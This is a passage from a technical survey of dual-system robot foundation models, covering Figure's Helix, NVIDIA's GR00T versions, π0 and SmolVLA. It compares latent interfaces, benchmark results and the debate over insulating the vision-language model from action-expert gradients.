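In Figure's tests, robots picked up thousands of household items they had not seen in training, from glassware to clothing, when given commands of the form "Pick up the [X]". Asked for the "desert item", a robot used its nearest hand to pick a toy cactus out of a group of objects. In another demonstration, two robots put away groceries together. Figure says it excluded all training items from its evaluations, but The Robot Report, a trade publication, wrote that the robots had "supposedly" never encountered the objects.

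The cactus is the most informative case. S1 has no access to the words, so the vector must have carried enough information to single out the cactus. That doesn't require much information, since four bits are enough to pick one object out of 16. S2 could also have passed the word "cactus" to a controller that can interpret simple nouns. The choice of hand and the shape of the grasp also reveal little about the vector, because S1 could work out both from its own camera image once the target is identified.

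Figure describes no latent vector passing between the two robots in the grocery demonstration. Both robots ran the same weights, and each received its own command in words, for instance to hand a bag of cookies to the robot on its right. Each robot's S1 then adjusted to the partner's movements as the robot saw them. Because the commands divided the task, each robot's vector only had to convey that robot's part.

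### Helix 02

Figure extended Helix to control the robot's whole body in January 2026. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network, System 0 (S0), that works below the other two. S0 has 10 million parameters and keeps the robot balanced by sending commands to its actuators 1,000 times a second. It learned in simulation to imitate more than 1,000 hours of human movement, and it replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

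S1 now also controls the legs and has new inputs from palm cameras and from fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams. It still receives its goals from S2 as learned latents, which carry the meaning of the task but which engineers cannot read. S1 then sends joint targets to S0, and engineers can check these against the robot's actual position.

Figure describes S2's output in Helix 02 as a "sequence of semantic latents", whereas it had earlier described a single vector. The new phrase could mean that S2 passes several vectors at once, which would let each message carry more information, or that it passes one vector after another as the task progresses, as the first Helix already did. Figure doesn't specify which, but the second reading fits the context better because Figure gives S2 the job of putting behaviours in order.

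In the main four-minute demonstration, the robot unloads a dishwasher, puts the dishes away, then reloads the machine and starts it. It performs 61 actions in the right order without human help, about one every four seconds. The Decoder pointed out in *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* that Figure had released no data on error rates.

Figure says that the robot keeps track of the task over these minutes. The latents are only one possible explanation. Much of the progress is visible in the kitchen itself, since an empty rack shows that the unloading is done. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that Figure trained the versions before Helix 2.5 on data from the places where the robots would work. If the recordings from that kitchen always followed the same order, S1 could have learned much of the sequence from its own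 cameras. Figure also doesn't say whether S2 received one command for the whole run or a series of commands such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", one of Figure's examples.

### Helix 2.5

Adcock (2026), Figure's founder and chief executive, announced Helix 2.5 on 17 September 2026. Figure tested the robot in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area without first collecting any data in them. The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys into a basket, fold four towels and put them into a basket, or make a bed. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without a safety intervention by a person.

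Figure compared two models with the same architecture and the same task-specific training. One began that training from random weights. The other had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing chores and other work. PyTorchKR, in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, lists the counts from Figure's chart:

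| Task | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the first total as 9%, which does not match the counts. With 420 attempts per model, chance cannot explain the difference, so the pretraining clearly helped the robot cope with new homes and objects. It did not make the robot reliable, since the robot still failed 183 times. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), quotes Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, as arguing that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization.

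The experiment is much less informative about how an instruction reaches the controller, because Figure fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each of the three tasks. A copy that has learned only to fold towels does not need an instruction to do so, and could do well with a latent that never changed, or with no latent.

It isn't clear whether Helix 2.5 has a latent of the earlier kind. Adcock's announcement links to Figure's write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. A detailed summary of that write-up by the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology (腾讯科技), *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, covers the tests, the comparison and the effect of adding more data, but doesn't mention S1, S2 or a latent between them. It does report a change in training that bears on the design. Helix 02 started from a pretrained VLM, whereas Helix 2.5 started from random weights and trained on Index alone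 before learning the three tasks.

That removes the original reason for S2, which was to bring knowledge from the internet into the robot's movements. The new training may still use language, because Figure's *Introducing Index* describes text captions at several levels of detail for every recording. But a model could learn from such captions with or without a separate slow system. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reports that Figure has since used Index to train a newer model, which Adcock calls "baby AGI", but gives no details of its architecture.

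### What Figure has not published

The announcements of Helix and Helix 02 leave several basic facts about the latent undisclosed:

- **Size.** Figure does not give the length of the vector. It could be as long as one of OpenVLA's hidden states, or much shorter if Figure compresses S2's output before passing it on.
- **Origin.** The vector could be the hidden state of a special token, as in LCB, or an average over many tokens. Figure does not name the VLM or the layer either.
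- **Comparison with text.** There is no ablation in which the same S1 receives a written subgoal from S2 in place of the vector.
- **Dependence on the vector.** Figure reports no test in which S1 receives a blank vector, or one from a different command.
- **Probing.** Figure has not reported any attempt to decode the object, the action or the stage of the task from the vector.
- **Success rates.** Neither announcement states how often the robot failed.
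- **Changes in Helix 02.** The size and speed of the new S2 are missing, as is the number of latents it passes at a time.

The blank-vector test would take little compute because it needs no retraining, and it would show how far S1 relies on S2 in a familiar kitchen. The comparison with text would require training a second model on the same 500 hours, but it would be the only direct evidence on whether Helix gains anything from a message that people cannot read. Outside researchers cannot run either test without Helix's weights, so they have turned to open models with a similar structure, such as OpenHelix.

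## NVIDIA's GR00T and the passing of many hidden states

NVIDIA released GR00T N1, an open model for humanoid robots, in March 2025, a month after Figure announced Helix. Its slow system passes on a hidden state for every token of the camera images and the instruction, rather than a single vector, and the fast system selects the information it uses from these states. NVIDIA published the weights and a detailed paper, *GR00T N1* (2025), so outsiders know far more about this interface than about Figure's.

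### From camera image to action chunk

The released model has 2.2 billion parameters. The slow system, a VLM called Eagle-2, accounts for 1.34 billion of them. Most of the rest belong to the fast system, a diffusion transformer roughly ten times the size of Helix's S1. One run goes as follows:

1. Eagle-2 takes each camera image at 224 by 224 pixels and converts it into 64 tokens. The instruction adds text tokens, in the same chat format that the VLM learned in its own pretraining.
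2. The tokens pass through the language model as far as its 12th layer. The hidden states at that layer, one for each token, are the latent.
3. Small networks specific to the type of robot convert its joint positions and a chunk of 16 noisy actions into vectors of a standard length.
4. The diffusion transformer processes these vectors in two kinds of layer, which alternate. In the self-attention layers, the actions and the robot's state exchange information with each other. In the cross-attention layers, they draw on the VLM's hidden states.
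5. After four denoising steps, another robot-specific network converts the result into motor commands.

NVIDIA's researchers chose the 12th layer by experiment. They found that hidden states from the middle of the language model made GR00T N1 faster and more successful than those from the last layer, though the paper gives no figures. Besides the visual detail that middle layers may preserve, a likely reason for the higher success rate is that the last layers specialise in predicting the next word, which a controller doesn't need. A drawback of stopping early is that the VLM writes no reply for people to read alongside the latent, whereas LCB's VLM does.

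The training loss is the flow-matching loss from the first section, with the hidden states and the robot's state as context. (The paper repeats π0's mismatch between the sign of the target and the stepping rule.) A second term concerns the latent directly:

L = L_flow + ‖ x_pred − x_true ‖²

Here *x_true* is the centre of the target object in the image, as located by a separate object detector, and *x_pred* is the prediction of that point by a linear layer applied to the VLM's output. This term favours hidden states from which a simple calculation can recover the object's position. An engineer could keep the linear layer and plot its prediction on the camera image. *GR00T N1* does not report the accuracy of these predictions or any use of them to monitor the robot.

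The paper gives rates of 10 Hz for the slow system and 120 Hz for the fast one, and says a chunk of 16 actions takes 63.9 milliseconds to produce on an NVIDIA L40 graphics card. The 120 Hz is probably the rate of actions, because running the diffusion transformer 120 times a second would leave only 8.3 milliseconds for each run. At ten VLM runs a second, each run has to supply 12 actions, fewer than the 16 in a chunk. The fast system may therefore need to run only once for each run of the slow one, whereas Helix's S1 runs more than 20 times.

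### One vector and 224

For a robot with three cameras and a 32-token instruction, GR00T N1 passes 3 × 64 + 32 = 224 hidden states, plus a few for the chat format, while LCB passes one. If each hidden state had 2,048 numbers, as in π0's language model, GR00T N1's 224 hidden states would contain 458,752 numbers in total.

The difference in useful information is much smaller than that, because neighbouring parts of an image resemble each other and most of a kitchen has nothing to do with the cup. The main advantage of the longer message is that the fast system can select from it, whereas a single vector has to contain everything any of the 16 actions in a chunk might need. Each image token starts as one small square of the image, so an action's query can match the key of the token that shows the cup's handle. As in RoboDual, different actions can also draw on different vectors, the first mostly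 on tokens near the cup and the last on tokens near the sink.

### Results in simulation and on the GR-1

*GR00T N1* compares the model with two controllers that have no VLM, BC-Transformer (which DP-VLA also used) and Diffusion Policy (which generates action chunks by diffusion). The simulated tests used 100 demonstrations per task. The real robot was the GR-1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Fourier.

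| Test | BC-Transformer | Diffusion Policy | GR00T N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa kitchen, 24 tasks | 26.3% | 25.6% | 32.1% |
| Two-armed tasks, 9 tasks | 53.9% | 56.1% | 66.5% |
| Simulated GR-1 at a table, 24 tasks | 16.1% | 32.7% | 50.0% |
| Real GR-1, all demonstrations | not tested | 46.4% | 76.8% |
| Real GR-1, a tenth of the demonstrations | not tested | 10.2% | 42.6% |

The simulated GR-1 tasks are the best test of instruction following, because most of their scenes contain extra objects and containers that the robot has to ignore. GR00T N1 has its largest simulated lead over Diffusion Policy on these tasks, although the lead shrinks from 17 percentage points to 9 when each task has 300 demonstrations. In the RoboCasa kitchen, GR00T N1 turned the sink spout in 42.2% of attempts, compared with 11.8% for Diffusion Policy. NVIDIA's researchers say that Diffusion Policy often misidentified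 the task.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the interface, because GR00T N1 had also trained on about 8,400 hours of robot recordings, human videos, simulations and generated videos, and the other two controllers had not. The real-robot scores include partial credit and are based on ten attempts for most tasks.

The GR00T N1 paper reports that, before any training on specific tasks, the model could pick up an apple with its left hand, pass it to the right and put it in a basket. After training on demonstrations that used only the right hand, it failed in the same situation. The VLM's language layers stayed frozen throughout, though its image encoder did not, so the main change was probably in how the diffusion transformer responded to the hidden states. If so, nobody can predict what a latent will make the robot do by examining only the slow system.

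### N1.5 and the fruit test

NVIDIA's *Gr00t-N1.5* (2025) reports a test of whether the robot follows language. Two fruits lie on a table, and the robot has to put the one named in the instruction on a plate. GR00T N1 went for the right fruit 46.6% of the time, which is about chance. N1.5, released in June 2025, did so 93.3% of the time. NVIDIA does not state the number of attempts, but the percentages are consistent with 14 and 28 out of 30.

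Overall success rose from 43.3% with N1 to 83.0% with N1.5. Dividing these figures by the rates of correct choice shows that N1 finished about 93% of the attempts in which it chose the right fruit, and N1.5 about 89%. N1.5 was no better at moving the fruit, so the whole gain came from choosing the right one more often. N1 had averaged 82% on pick-and-place tasks in its own paper, yet it chose between the two fruits at random, even though it passed every token of the instruction to its fast system.

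NVIDIA changed several things at once in N1.5. N1 trained the VLM's image encoder, but N1.5 freezes the entire VLM, which protects it against forgetting. The VLM is a newer version of Eagle, tuned to locate objects from descriptions, with a simpler connection between its image encoder and its language model. N1.5 also adds a loss, FLARE, that trains the model to match an embedding of the future scene.

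To test the architecture separately, NVIDIA trained N1 and N1.5 from scratch on the same simulated tasks. Success rose from 52.8% to 93.2% on Language Table and from 36.4% to 54.4% on five GR-1 tasks that require language. The improvement therefore did not depend on N1.5's larger collection of robot data. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from freezing the VLM, and NVIDIA's explanations differ. NVIDIA first credits the frozen VLM and the simpler connection, and later the VLM's better grounding, FLARE and additional training data.

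### N1.6 and N1.7

N1.5 passed the frozen VLM's hidden states through four transformer layers before they reached the controller, a diffusion transformer, according to NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.6* (December 2025). N1.6 removes these layers and instead unfreezes the VLM's top four layers during pretraining. Both versions thus seem to have four trainable layers just before the controller, but in N1.6 those layers start with the VLM's pretrained weights.

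| Version | Slow system | Trainable part of the VLM | Connection to the fast system |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1, March 2025 | Eagle-2 | Image encoder | 12th-layer hidden states |
| N1.5, June 2025 | Newer Eagle | None | Hidden states through a four-layer adapter |
| N1.6, December 2025 | Variant of Cosmos-2B | Top four layers, in pretraining | Hidden states without the adapter |
| N1.7, April 2026 | Cosmos-Reason2-2B | Not stated | Intermediate hidden states |

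N1.6 also doubles the diffusion transformer from 16 layers to 32. NVIDIA did not repeat the fruit test with this version. The company writes that following language across many tasks remains a challenge for current VLAs, and that labelling the recordings in finer steps helped but did not make the robot robust. The 93.3% for N1.5 is therefore best treated as specific to the test with two fruits on a table.

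NVIDIA (2026) says that N1.7's VLM breaks tasks down, reasons in several steps and outputs "high-level action tokens". *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* (2026), which uses N1.7 as a baseline, describes the output as intermediate hidden states of the VLM, to which the diffusion transformer cross-attends. The message is therefore still as unreadable as in N1, though "action tokens" sounds like a list of commands. NVIDIA's announcement reports large gains in dexterity from 20,854 hours of human video, but no result for language following.

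### GR00T 2 and the turn to video

NVIDIA's newest model, GR00T 2, does not follow this pattern. It is a world action model, which predicts future video and robot actions together. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) announced it on 9 November 2026. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, had previewed a successor to the N1 series based on DreamZero, a research model of the same type, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world*.

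In *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, 易 (2026) writes that a single diffusion transformer in GR00T 2 predicts both the upcoming camera frames and the robot's movements. By that description, no separate action network reads a VLM's hidden states. The change lets the model learn from ordinary video, which shows what happens next but contains no motor commands. Its training data include about 403,000 hours of first-person human video and 23,500 hours of remote-controlled robot operation.

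NVIDIA tested its GR00T model on 50 tasks the robot had not performed before. The average success rate was 40% with no demonstrations of the task, 71% with one and 95% with five. A smaller version, GR00T 2 Turbo, takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction on a humanoid's onboard computer, and a faster whole-body controller carries out the actions.

A reasoning model can still work above GR00T 2, planning the task and checking progress. Docca describes the two as connected through a programming interface, so an engineer can record and read the calls between them. 易 reports that in a test of assembling three kinds of toys, the robot succeeded in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts per toy with the reasoning model and in 71 to 84 without it. The test did not compare these calls with a learned latent, but it does show that a reasoning model connected through a readable interface can help considerably when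 the task is long and parts get dropped.

GR00T 2 may still pass latent vectors internally. Docca says that NVIDIA built it on Cosmos, the company's family of world models, and NVIDIA has said that its GEAR research team is developing video action models with Cosmos 3. NVIDIA describes Cosmos 3 as combining a vision-language "reasoner tower" with a diffusion "generator tower". If GR00T 2 keeps both towers, hidden states probably still pass from one to the other. The release of GR00T 2's weights, planned for December 2026, should settle whether they do.

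A model that predicts video can still pass a latent to its controller. DiT4DiT, another world action model that *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* uses as a baseline, has one transformer for video and another for actions. The action transformer cross-attends to features taken partway through the video transformer's denoising, and the model never turns those features into video frames.

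### Attention at every layer in π0 and SmolVLA

The π0 family, from the company Physical Intelligence, connects its two networks more closely than GR00T N1 does. Its action expert has as many layers as its VLM, and at each layer the action tokens attend to a joint list of the VLM's tokens and their own:

outputₗ = softmax( Qₗᵃ [Kₗᵛ ; Kₗᵃ]ᵀ / √d ) [Vₗᵛ ; Vₗᵃ]

The subscript *l* marks the layer, *a* the action expert, and *v* the VLM, and the semicolon joins two lists. In π0, image and text tokens cannot attend to action tokens, so the VLM's keys and values don't depend on the actions. The model can therefore compute them once and reuse them in all ten denoising steps. π0.5 likewise shares self-attention layers between its VLM and its action network.

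This lets the action expert use both early layers, which stay closer to the picture, and later ones, where the instruction and the image have had more chance to combine. With the 800 tokens described earlier and the 18 layers of π0's language model, the action expert can draw on 14,400 hidden states, compared with 224 in the GR00T N1 example.

SmolVLA, a 2025 model from Hugging Face with about 450 million parameters, falls between the two designs. Like GR00T N1, it stops partway through the VLM, after half the language layers. Its action expert can use all the layers up to that point, and alternates between cross-attention to the VLM and self-attention among the actions.

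*GR00T N1* argues that plain cross-attention leaves engineers freer to choose both networks than π0's design, which requires the two networks' layers to match. NVIDIA has used that freedom, replacing the VLM in each later version of the N1 series and doubling the depth of the diffusion transformer while keeping the same kind of connection. It still had to train the networks to work together again each time.

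### The dispute over the name

Cui and colleagues' stricter definition excludes GR00T N1 and π0 because their fast systems have no camera input. GR00T N1's diffusion transformer receives the robot's joint positions directly but gets all its information about the scene through the VLM.

Cui and colleagues' experimental support is thin. They tested RoboFlamingo, a single-system model, on CALVIN tasks in which the object moves while the robot tries to grasp it. RoboFlamingo succeeded every time with stationary objects and never with moving ones, while 3D Diffuser Actor, the small controller that LCB also used, succeeded in 46% to 84% of attempts with moving objects. They trace RoboFlamingo's failure to its use of six past frames. The latents from those frames stayed nearly constant in training and began to change once the objects moved. This problem with one model's memory doesn't apply to a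 model that acts on the current images. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of a dual system has always been ambiguous and that they had not tested GR00T N1 or π0.

Timing is a better argument that GR00T N1 behaves like a single network, at least in reaction speed. If someone nudges the cup, its fast system cannot respond until the VLM has processed a new image, up to 100 milliseconds later at 10 Hz. Extra runs of the diffusion transformer in between would use new joint angles but an old image. Helix's S1, by contrast, gets a new image every 5 milliseconds. GR00T N1 is still fairly quick for a single network, since at 63.9 milliseconds per chunk it could complete about 15 runs a second.

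GR00T N1's hidden states are still a message in the sense that matters for legibility. The VLM computes them before the diffusion transformer starts, and the diffusion transformer cannot alter them and has no other source of information about the instruction. These hidden states also have to convey the scene, whereas Helix's vector mainly has to convey what S1 should do, because S1 has its own view of the scene.

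The blank-vector test that would suit Helix doesn't work on GR00T N1, because blanking its hidden states would also remove what the robot sees, and researchers could learn nothing about the command from its failure. A better test keeps the picture and changes only the words, as the fruit test in effect does. Similarly, if researchers decode a cup's position from these hidden states, it may only mean that the camera saw the cup, not that the robot is about to pick it up. The same caution applies to N1.5, which researchers have since used for interpretability experiments.

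In π0, even locating the message is harder because it consists of keys and values at every layer. If a researcher replaces them at one layer, the original information is still available at all the others.

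## Training the two systems through the latent

A dual-system model is end-to-end trainable if training can use errors in the robot's movement to adjust every network that contributed to them, including the slow system. Designers often cite this as the main advantage of a latent over a written instruction. Several leading models nevertheless block these adjustments because such changes can damage what the vision-language model (VLM) learned from the internet. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have produced conflicting results on whether blocking them helps.

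### How an error reaches the slow system

Helix's training multiplies three derivatives to work out how the VLM's weights should change. The same rule covers models that pass many vectors, such as GR00T N1, with one product for each vector:

∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂zᵢ · ∂zᵢ/∂θ

Here *L* is the loss, *a* is the fast system's action, *zᵢ* are the vectors it receives, and *θ* are the slow system's weights. Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre to the left of the cup, and raising one number in *z* would move it to the right. If raising a certain weight in the VLM raises that number, training raises the weight slightly, without anyone having to decide what the number represents.

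Passing a sentence to the fast system breaks this chain because words are discrete. If the VLM gives "cup" a score of 5.0 and "jug" 3.0, a small change to the weights might raise "cup" to 5.1, but the fast system would still receive the word "cup". The derivative of the message with respect to the weights is therefore zero almost everywhere, and so is the whole product. Engineers can still train a VLM to write good instructions, but they need either examples of the right sentences or many trial runs in which they reward the sentences that led to success.

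In LCB, HiRT and Helix, planning and control run in separate networks, but gradients still flow from one to the other. *UniFS* argues that keeping planning and control in separate modules hinders end-to-end training because gradients can't flow between them, which is true of modules that exchange text and of RoboDual, whose designers trained its networks separately.

Gradients can also pass through frozen weights without changing them. In GR00T N1, they pass through the VLM's frozen language layers to reach the image encoder.

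### The argument for joint training

The argument starts from the claim that a VLM trained on internet data doesn't represent everything a controller needs, such as the exact angle of a handle. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that performance on real robots fell as low as 0% when the VLM was frozen. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* that freezing it also consistently gave them poor results.

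A fast system with its own camera input depends less on the VLM. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the VLM frozen and train only the fast system, which has its own image encoder. They say freezing the VLM would not work without this encoder, because the VLM's image features are not adapted to the robot and arrive late. Their humanoid succeeded in 23 of 24 pick-and-place attempts.

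Joint training also assumes that the action error is a good training signal for the VLM. With flow matching, the error depends partly on random noise, so each gradient is noisy. Allshire and colleagues reduce this gradient noise by running the VLM once and the much smaller fast system eight times, with different random noise each time, and averaging the gradients. This makes a training step only about 1.5% slower. The signal may also be weak. In X Square Robot's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), the flow-matching loss accounts for only about 5% of the update to the VLM after the early stage of training. The rest comes from losses on the VLM's own predictions.

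Those losses suggest that the fast system's error may not be the only way to teach the VLM about movement. A VLM can also learn to predict the recorded actions as tokens, as RT-2 and OpenVLA do, even if the robot never uses those tokens in operation. If this works equally well, the need for a gradient from the fast system is no longer a reason to prefer a latent to a sentence, because a VLM that sends sentences could learn from action tokens too.

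The last premise is that joint training leaves the VLM's existing knowledge intact. This is the most disputed part of the argument, and doubts about it are the main reason some designers block the gradient.

### OpenHelix's tests

In May 2025, Cui and colleagues tested several ways of training LCB's design, with LLaVA as the slow system and 3D Diffuser Actor as the fast one. They scored each version on the first 100 CALVIN chains by the average number of tasks completed out of five. In the versions below, the fast system started from pretrained weights and kept learning.

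| What changes in LLaVA | CLIP loss | Original instructions | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen) | Yes | 3.30 | 1.46 |
| Nothing (frozen) | No | 3.33 | not reported |
| Its weights (fine-tuned) | Yes | 3.53 | 1.74 |
| Its weights (fine-tuned) | No | 3.13 | not reported |
| Only the new ACT token | Yes | 3.28 | 2.09 |
| Only the new ACT token | No | 3.45 | 2.13 |

Three of these averages (3.33, 3.13 and 2.09) don't match the completion shares printed beside them, which give 3.19, 2.92 and 2.18.

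Fine-tuning LLaVA worked better with LCB's CLIP loss, plausibly because without it LLaVA's latents can drift away from the sentence embeddings the controller was trained on and disrupt its attention patterns. The loss makes little difference when LLaVA is frozen, since LLaVA can't drift in that case.

Training only the new token gave the best results on reworded instructions. The gradient passes through all of LLaVA but changes only one embedding, so LLaVA can still use everything it learned about synonyms and phrasing. Retaining that knowledge can't fully explain the result, because the frozen version retains it too and had the lowest score. A trained token can probably also draw out information that suits the controller.

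Pretraining the fast system also helped. With LLaVA fine-tuned and the CLIP loss included, a pretrained controller scored 3.53 and one trained from scratch scored 2.85. A pretrained controller can already move the arm and only has to adapt to a new form of instruction, while an untrained one has to learn both at once. Even with LLaVA, the controller trained from scratch scored lower than 3D Diffuser Actor alone, which reaches 3.27.

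The projector, which converts LLaVA's hidden state to the length that the controller expects, starts with random weights. In OpenHelix's final recipe, the first 2,000 training steps adjust only the projector and the new token, and the controller starts to learn after that. When Cui and colleagues skipped this alignment stage, all three versions they tried scored 0.

A random projector sends the controller meaningless vectors, and the errors can ruin the controller's weights before the projector improves. The version with a frozen LLaVA also failed, so damage to the VLM can't explain the failure. But even a controller that ignores its instructions should occasionally complete the right task, and Cui and colleagues say a controller trained from scratch doesn't need the alignment stage. A score of exactly 0 therefore suggests training failed in this set-up, perhaps because of the learning rate.

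With only 100 chains, the completion shares imply a standard error of about 0.24 for the difference between two versions. Chance probably doesn't explain the benefit of a pretrained controller (0.68) or the trained token's lead over the frozen LLaVA on reworded instructions (0.67), but it could explain the token's lead over full fine-tuning (0.39). The effect of the CLIP loss is harder to judge because it is 0.40 when calculated from the printed averages and 0.61 when calculated from the completion shares.

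Cui and colleagues later ran the token-only version on all 1,000 chains, and its scores fell to 3.30 on the original instructions and 1.72 on the reworded ones. The 3.30 is barely above the controller's own 3.27, and the 1.72 is slightly below the 1.78 that Shentu and colleagues reported for LCB, which fine-tunes LLaVA. The advantage of training only the token is therefore unproven.

### How training on actions can damage the VLM

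Catastrophic forgetting is a particular risk when engineers attach a new action expert to a pretrained VLM. The expert's weights start out random, so the derivative ∂a/∂z is also close to random, and the first gradients that reach the VLM change its weights in ways that have little to do with the task. Driess and colleagues say this is probably why π0, which is trained this way, often fails to follow instructions. In one of their examples, π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of trash instead.

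Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, add an explanation based on the data. A recording pairs one instruction with a long series of images and actions, so a new action expert can reduce its error quickly by learning which movements usually follow which images, without using the instruction. Its gradients then favour visual shortcuts and do little to preserve the VLM's understanding of language.

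Forgetting also has causes other than the action expert. X Square Robot's model lost 15.0 points on a test of general questions about real-world images, although its training data included questions about images. It gained 21.8 points on the company's own test of locating objects for a robot to handle. In a separate comparison, the company found that letting the action expert's gradient reach the VLM hardly changed scores on questions about images. Much of the loss may therefore come from training a VLM mostly on robot data, whatever route the gradient takes.

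### Knowledge insulation

Driess and colleagues, from Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, propose to let information through the interface but not gradients. They call this knowledge insulation. It changes π0's attention formula in two places:

outputₗ = softmax( Qₗᵃ [sg(Kₗᵛ) ; Kₗᵃ]ᵀ / √d ) [sg(Vₗᵛ) ; Vₗᵃ]

The stop-gradient operator sg returns its input unchanged when the network runs, but training treats the result as a constant. The action expert therefore still receives the VLM's keys and values in full, and the flow loss does not update the VLM's weights. *FineART* (2026), which uses the same method, states this as ∂L_flow/∂θ = 0, where θ is the VLM's weights.

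The VLM needs another way to learn about movement, so training adds a second loss:

L = L_token + α L_flow

L_token is the ordinary next-token prediction loss on text and recorded actions. A method called FAST turns each action chunk into tokens by describing the movement as a sum of slow and fast waves, rounding the strength of each wave, and merging common patterns into single tokens. The action expert cannot attend to these tokens, since it could otherwise copy the actions from them. The robot doesn't generate these action tokens during operation. Because the two losses now adjust separate sets of weights, *α* can be 1.

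Driess and colleagues write that blocking the gradient is sensible "if and only if" the VLM also learns to predict actions. Otherwise, the VLM would learn nothing directly about the movements the robot must make.

The clearest result is that the insulated model trains faster. In a task where a robot clears 12 objects from a table, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to perform about as well. The extra loss adds about 20% to the computation, but the faster learning saves more than that. A model that generates the FAST tokens and acts on them also learned quickly, but it took twice as long to clear the table.

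The gains in final performance are less certain. On the real tabletop tasks in DROID, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and the token-generating model 0.45, each with a margin of 0.09, so the ranges overlap. On LIBERO's four suites, the insulated model and π0 both average about 94%. In their own real-robot tests, Driess and colleagues tried each task only ten times per model.

Insulation was also compared with joint training that kept the action tokens but let the control system's gradient reach the VLM. When the training data also included image captions and questions about images, the jointly trained version often followed instructions well too. In a model trained on many types of robot, however, joint training still led to fewer completed tasks than insulation. Part of the protection attributed to insulation may therefore come from continuing to train the VLM on ordinary image and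 text data.

### Comparisons from 2026

Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* by training versions with and without action tokens, and with and without a stop-gradient, on otherwise matched data and settings. All versions kept training on image and text data. They used a driving model and two robot-arm models (a re-implementation of π0.5 and the open model MolmoAct2).

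| Simulated test | Action tokens | Insulated | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, share of route completed | Yes | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| Driving, share of route completed | No | 42.5% | 60.1% |
| π0.5 re-implementation, task progress | Yes | 19.5% | 30.7% |
| π0.5 re-implementation, task progress | No | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| MolmoAct2, task progress | Yes | 22.0% | 24.3% |
| MolmoAct2, task progress | No | 14.5% | 36.5% |

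Joint training did better than insulated training in every row. Insulated training did worst without action tokens, as Driess and colleagues' condition predicts. In driving, joint training without tokens matched insulated training with them, so the two signals can partly replace each other. Insulation did not protect the driving model's language either. When both versions were trained with action tokens, a separate model judged 64.7% of the insulated version's written explanations acceptable, and 64.9% of the joint version's.

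However, the order of training changes the result. When the driving VLM first trained alone on action tokens and other data, insulated and joint training completed almost the same share of the route (64.8% and 64.6%). The jointly trained model caused collisions in 11.7% of runs, compared with 7.6% for the insulated one.

Hancock and colleagues trained each version only once, with each driving run taking about 15,000 GPU-hours, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. The robot-arm models also performed poorly. A published version of π0.5, trained with insulation on far more robot data, reached 40.0% on the same tasks under another team's test procedure.

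X Square Robot made a similar comparison on five real-robot tasks:

| Training method | Average task progress |
|---|---|
| Joint, with action tokens | 57.0% |
| Insulated at first, then joint | 49.6% |
| Joint, without action tokens | 36.6% |
| Insulated, with action tokens | 31.9% |

X Square Robot's result contradicts Driess and colleagues more directly, since insulation ranked last even though the VLM learned from action tokens. The insulated action expert learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. So the 5% of the VLM's update that comes from the action expert may matter more than its size suggests. X Square Robot used its own action tokens instead of FAST, which may explain some of the disagreement.

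The form of the latent can matter as much as whether gradients flow through it. Allshire and colleagues compared three connections between a VLM and a small diffusion model on real robots. Cross-attention to all the VLM's final hidden states, with full gradients, reached 11.7% average progress. Adding insulation and FAST tokens raised this to 32.6%. The best version reached 61.4% with full gradients. It condensed the hidden states into eight vectors of 512 numbers and used them to rescale and shift the fast system's features, much as HiRT does.

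Allshire and colleagues conclude that gradients from a diffusion model are not inherently harmful to a VLM. They did not test the condensed latent with insulation, so the experiment can't show how much the gradient contributed. Their best controller without a VLM reached 67.5%, which suggests these tasks require little of the knowledge that insulation is meant to protect.

Xu and colleagues address the problem by training the action expert before it can affect the VLM. It first learns to predict movements from images without instructions, while the VLM is frozen. On four sets of simulated pick-and-place tasks, most of them with unfamiliar objects or containers, models trained jointly after this stage succeeded in 83.0% of attempts on average, and models trained with the gradient blocked succeeded in 80.5%. Without the stage, the averages were 61.0% and 57.0%. The VLM was not fine-tuned in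 any other way when the gradient was blocked, so the comparison is between joint training and a frozen VLM. Training the action expert first made a much larger difference than letting its gradient reach the VLM.

### What current models use

Current models differ in whether they let the control system's gradient reach the VLM. π0.6, a successor of π0.5, uses insulation, according to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026). The laboratory robot model in *LabVLA* (2026) also uses it, and the paper says that flow-matching gradients weaken the model's recognition of rare instruments. GR00T N1.5 freezes its VLM entirely. X Square Robot's model and the model in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) let the gradient through.

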